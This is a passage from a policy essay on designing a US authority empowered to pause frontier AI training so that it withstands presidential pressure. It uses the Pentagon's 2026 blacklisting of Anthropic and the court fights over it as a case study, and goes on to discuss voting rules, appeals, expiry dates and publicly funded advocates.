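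A president's view of AI can also change faster than the law. In June, two White House directives signalled a more cautious approach to advanced models (Klare, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026). On 14 September, Trump rejected calls for AI safeguards for the third time in three days (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026). Fifteen days later, he signed the accord with AI companies. The head of a pause authority might have had to follow each change or risk dismissal, even though Congress had passed no new law.

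Gadinis notes that the rival plans in Washington share a weakness, because under either one the president could dismiss the person in charge. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause until a new cabinet agency is in place, and Senator John Thune wants an office that could block a model's release.

#### The Pentagon against Anthropic

Political control could also produce a selective pause. Anthropic asked the government for assurances that it wouldn't use the company's AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, but the government rejected any restrictions, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain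 risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The judge called the government's record of its reasons "slim".

The Defense Department could have ended its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement, but it invoked a rarely used supply-chain law, as the Yale Journal on Regulation noted. Anthropic challenged the government's actions in two courts. In August a California court ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

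The appeals court split two to one. The majority thought that balancing the risks of a new technology was the defence secretary's responsibility, according to Krumins and Ligon's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) bases the legal argument for a rehearing on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still open in November.

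The government was restricting sales, not training, and it may have had genuine security concerns. But the dispute shows how hard a president can press one developer with laws written for other purposes. If a pause authority answered to the same president, its officials could order that developer to stop training and cite safety as the reason. Judges who defer to the government on military risks might well defer on AI risks too.

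A private body wouldn't fully escape this control if its orders had legal force. In 2024 the same appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private organisation probably can't exercise such power without government supervision. An AI version of FINRA might need similar approval before shutting a developer out of the industry, and the officials granting that approval would answer to the president.

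#### What Congress can still do

The Congressional Research Service describes some protections the ruling left in place. The Senate can refuse to confirm a president's nominees. Congress can also require a quorum or a supermajority for any decision, so that at least one member from outside the president's party must agree. But these rules can slow an agency down or stop it from acting.

A president can dismiss opponents and leave their seats empty, so it matters how the voting rule counts vacancies and what happens by default when the authority cannot act. If a decision needs four-fifths of the members present, the president's allies can soon supply all the votes. If it needs four votes out of five seats, dismissing two members leaves the authority unable to act. If development then continued by default, a president who opposed pauses could prevent them by making no appointments. If it halted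 by default, the same vacancies would stop frontier training, and developers would have a strong reason to demand new commissioners. But a president could also use that rule to impose a halt that Congress had never approved.

### Reasons, appeals and expiry dates

The judge in California could call the government's record slim because the government had to submit one. A statute could require the authority to publish its reasons for every halt and clearance, except for genuine secrets. Preparing reasons that will survive in court takes time, so the authority might have to begin an emergency halt first and publish its reasons within a week.

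Courts can also be slow. The appeals court in Washington ruled almost seven months after the designations, about half a year after a 30-day halt would have ended. A judge can suspend an order sooner, as the California judge did on 27 March. A specialised panel with a two-week deadline would help both sides, though it would draw on the same few experts as everyone else.

Ordinary appeals also favour developers. A company can challenge a halt, but since 1985 American courts have generally presumed that they can't review an agency's decision not to act. An official who wants to avoid being overruled therefore has a reason to clear doubtful models. Congress could correct this by giving another party the right to challenge a clearance.

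Expiry dates limit unwarranted pauses by making officials justify each renewal, but they also give developers repeated chances to end a warranted one. Suppose engineers need six months to fix a dangerous fault, and developers have a 10% chance of defeating each renewal. A halt that expired every 30 days would need five renewals and have a 59% chance of lasting long enough (0.9^5). With 90-day terms, it would need one renewal and have a 90% chance. But a mistaken halt could then last three months before anyone had to defend it again. Clearances should expire too, since developers keep changing their models after the tests.

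### Paying someone to object

Many American states fund an advocate to represent households when electricity companies ask regulators for higher prices. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public-interest groups to play a similar role, but a volunteer group would struggle to keep up with a developer's lawyers and engineers for years. A public advocate on AI would need a secure budget, access to confidential evidence and the right to appeal clearances.

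The advocate could become another target for capture. A president who appointed the advocate could pick someone who would never object. If a foundation funded the position, the advocate might share the foundation's view of AI. Funding it from the authority's levy would avoid dependence on a donor, but someone would still have to appoint the advocate.

A single advocate would also probably come from the safety movement, and so might rarely object that a halt had lasted too long. Congress could fund a second advocate to represent patients and others who lose when useful models arrive late. Officials would then hear well-prepared arguments both for and against a halt, and either advocate could appeal their decision.
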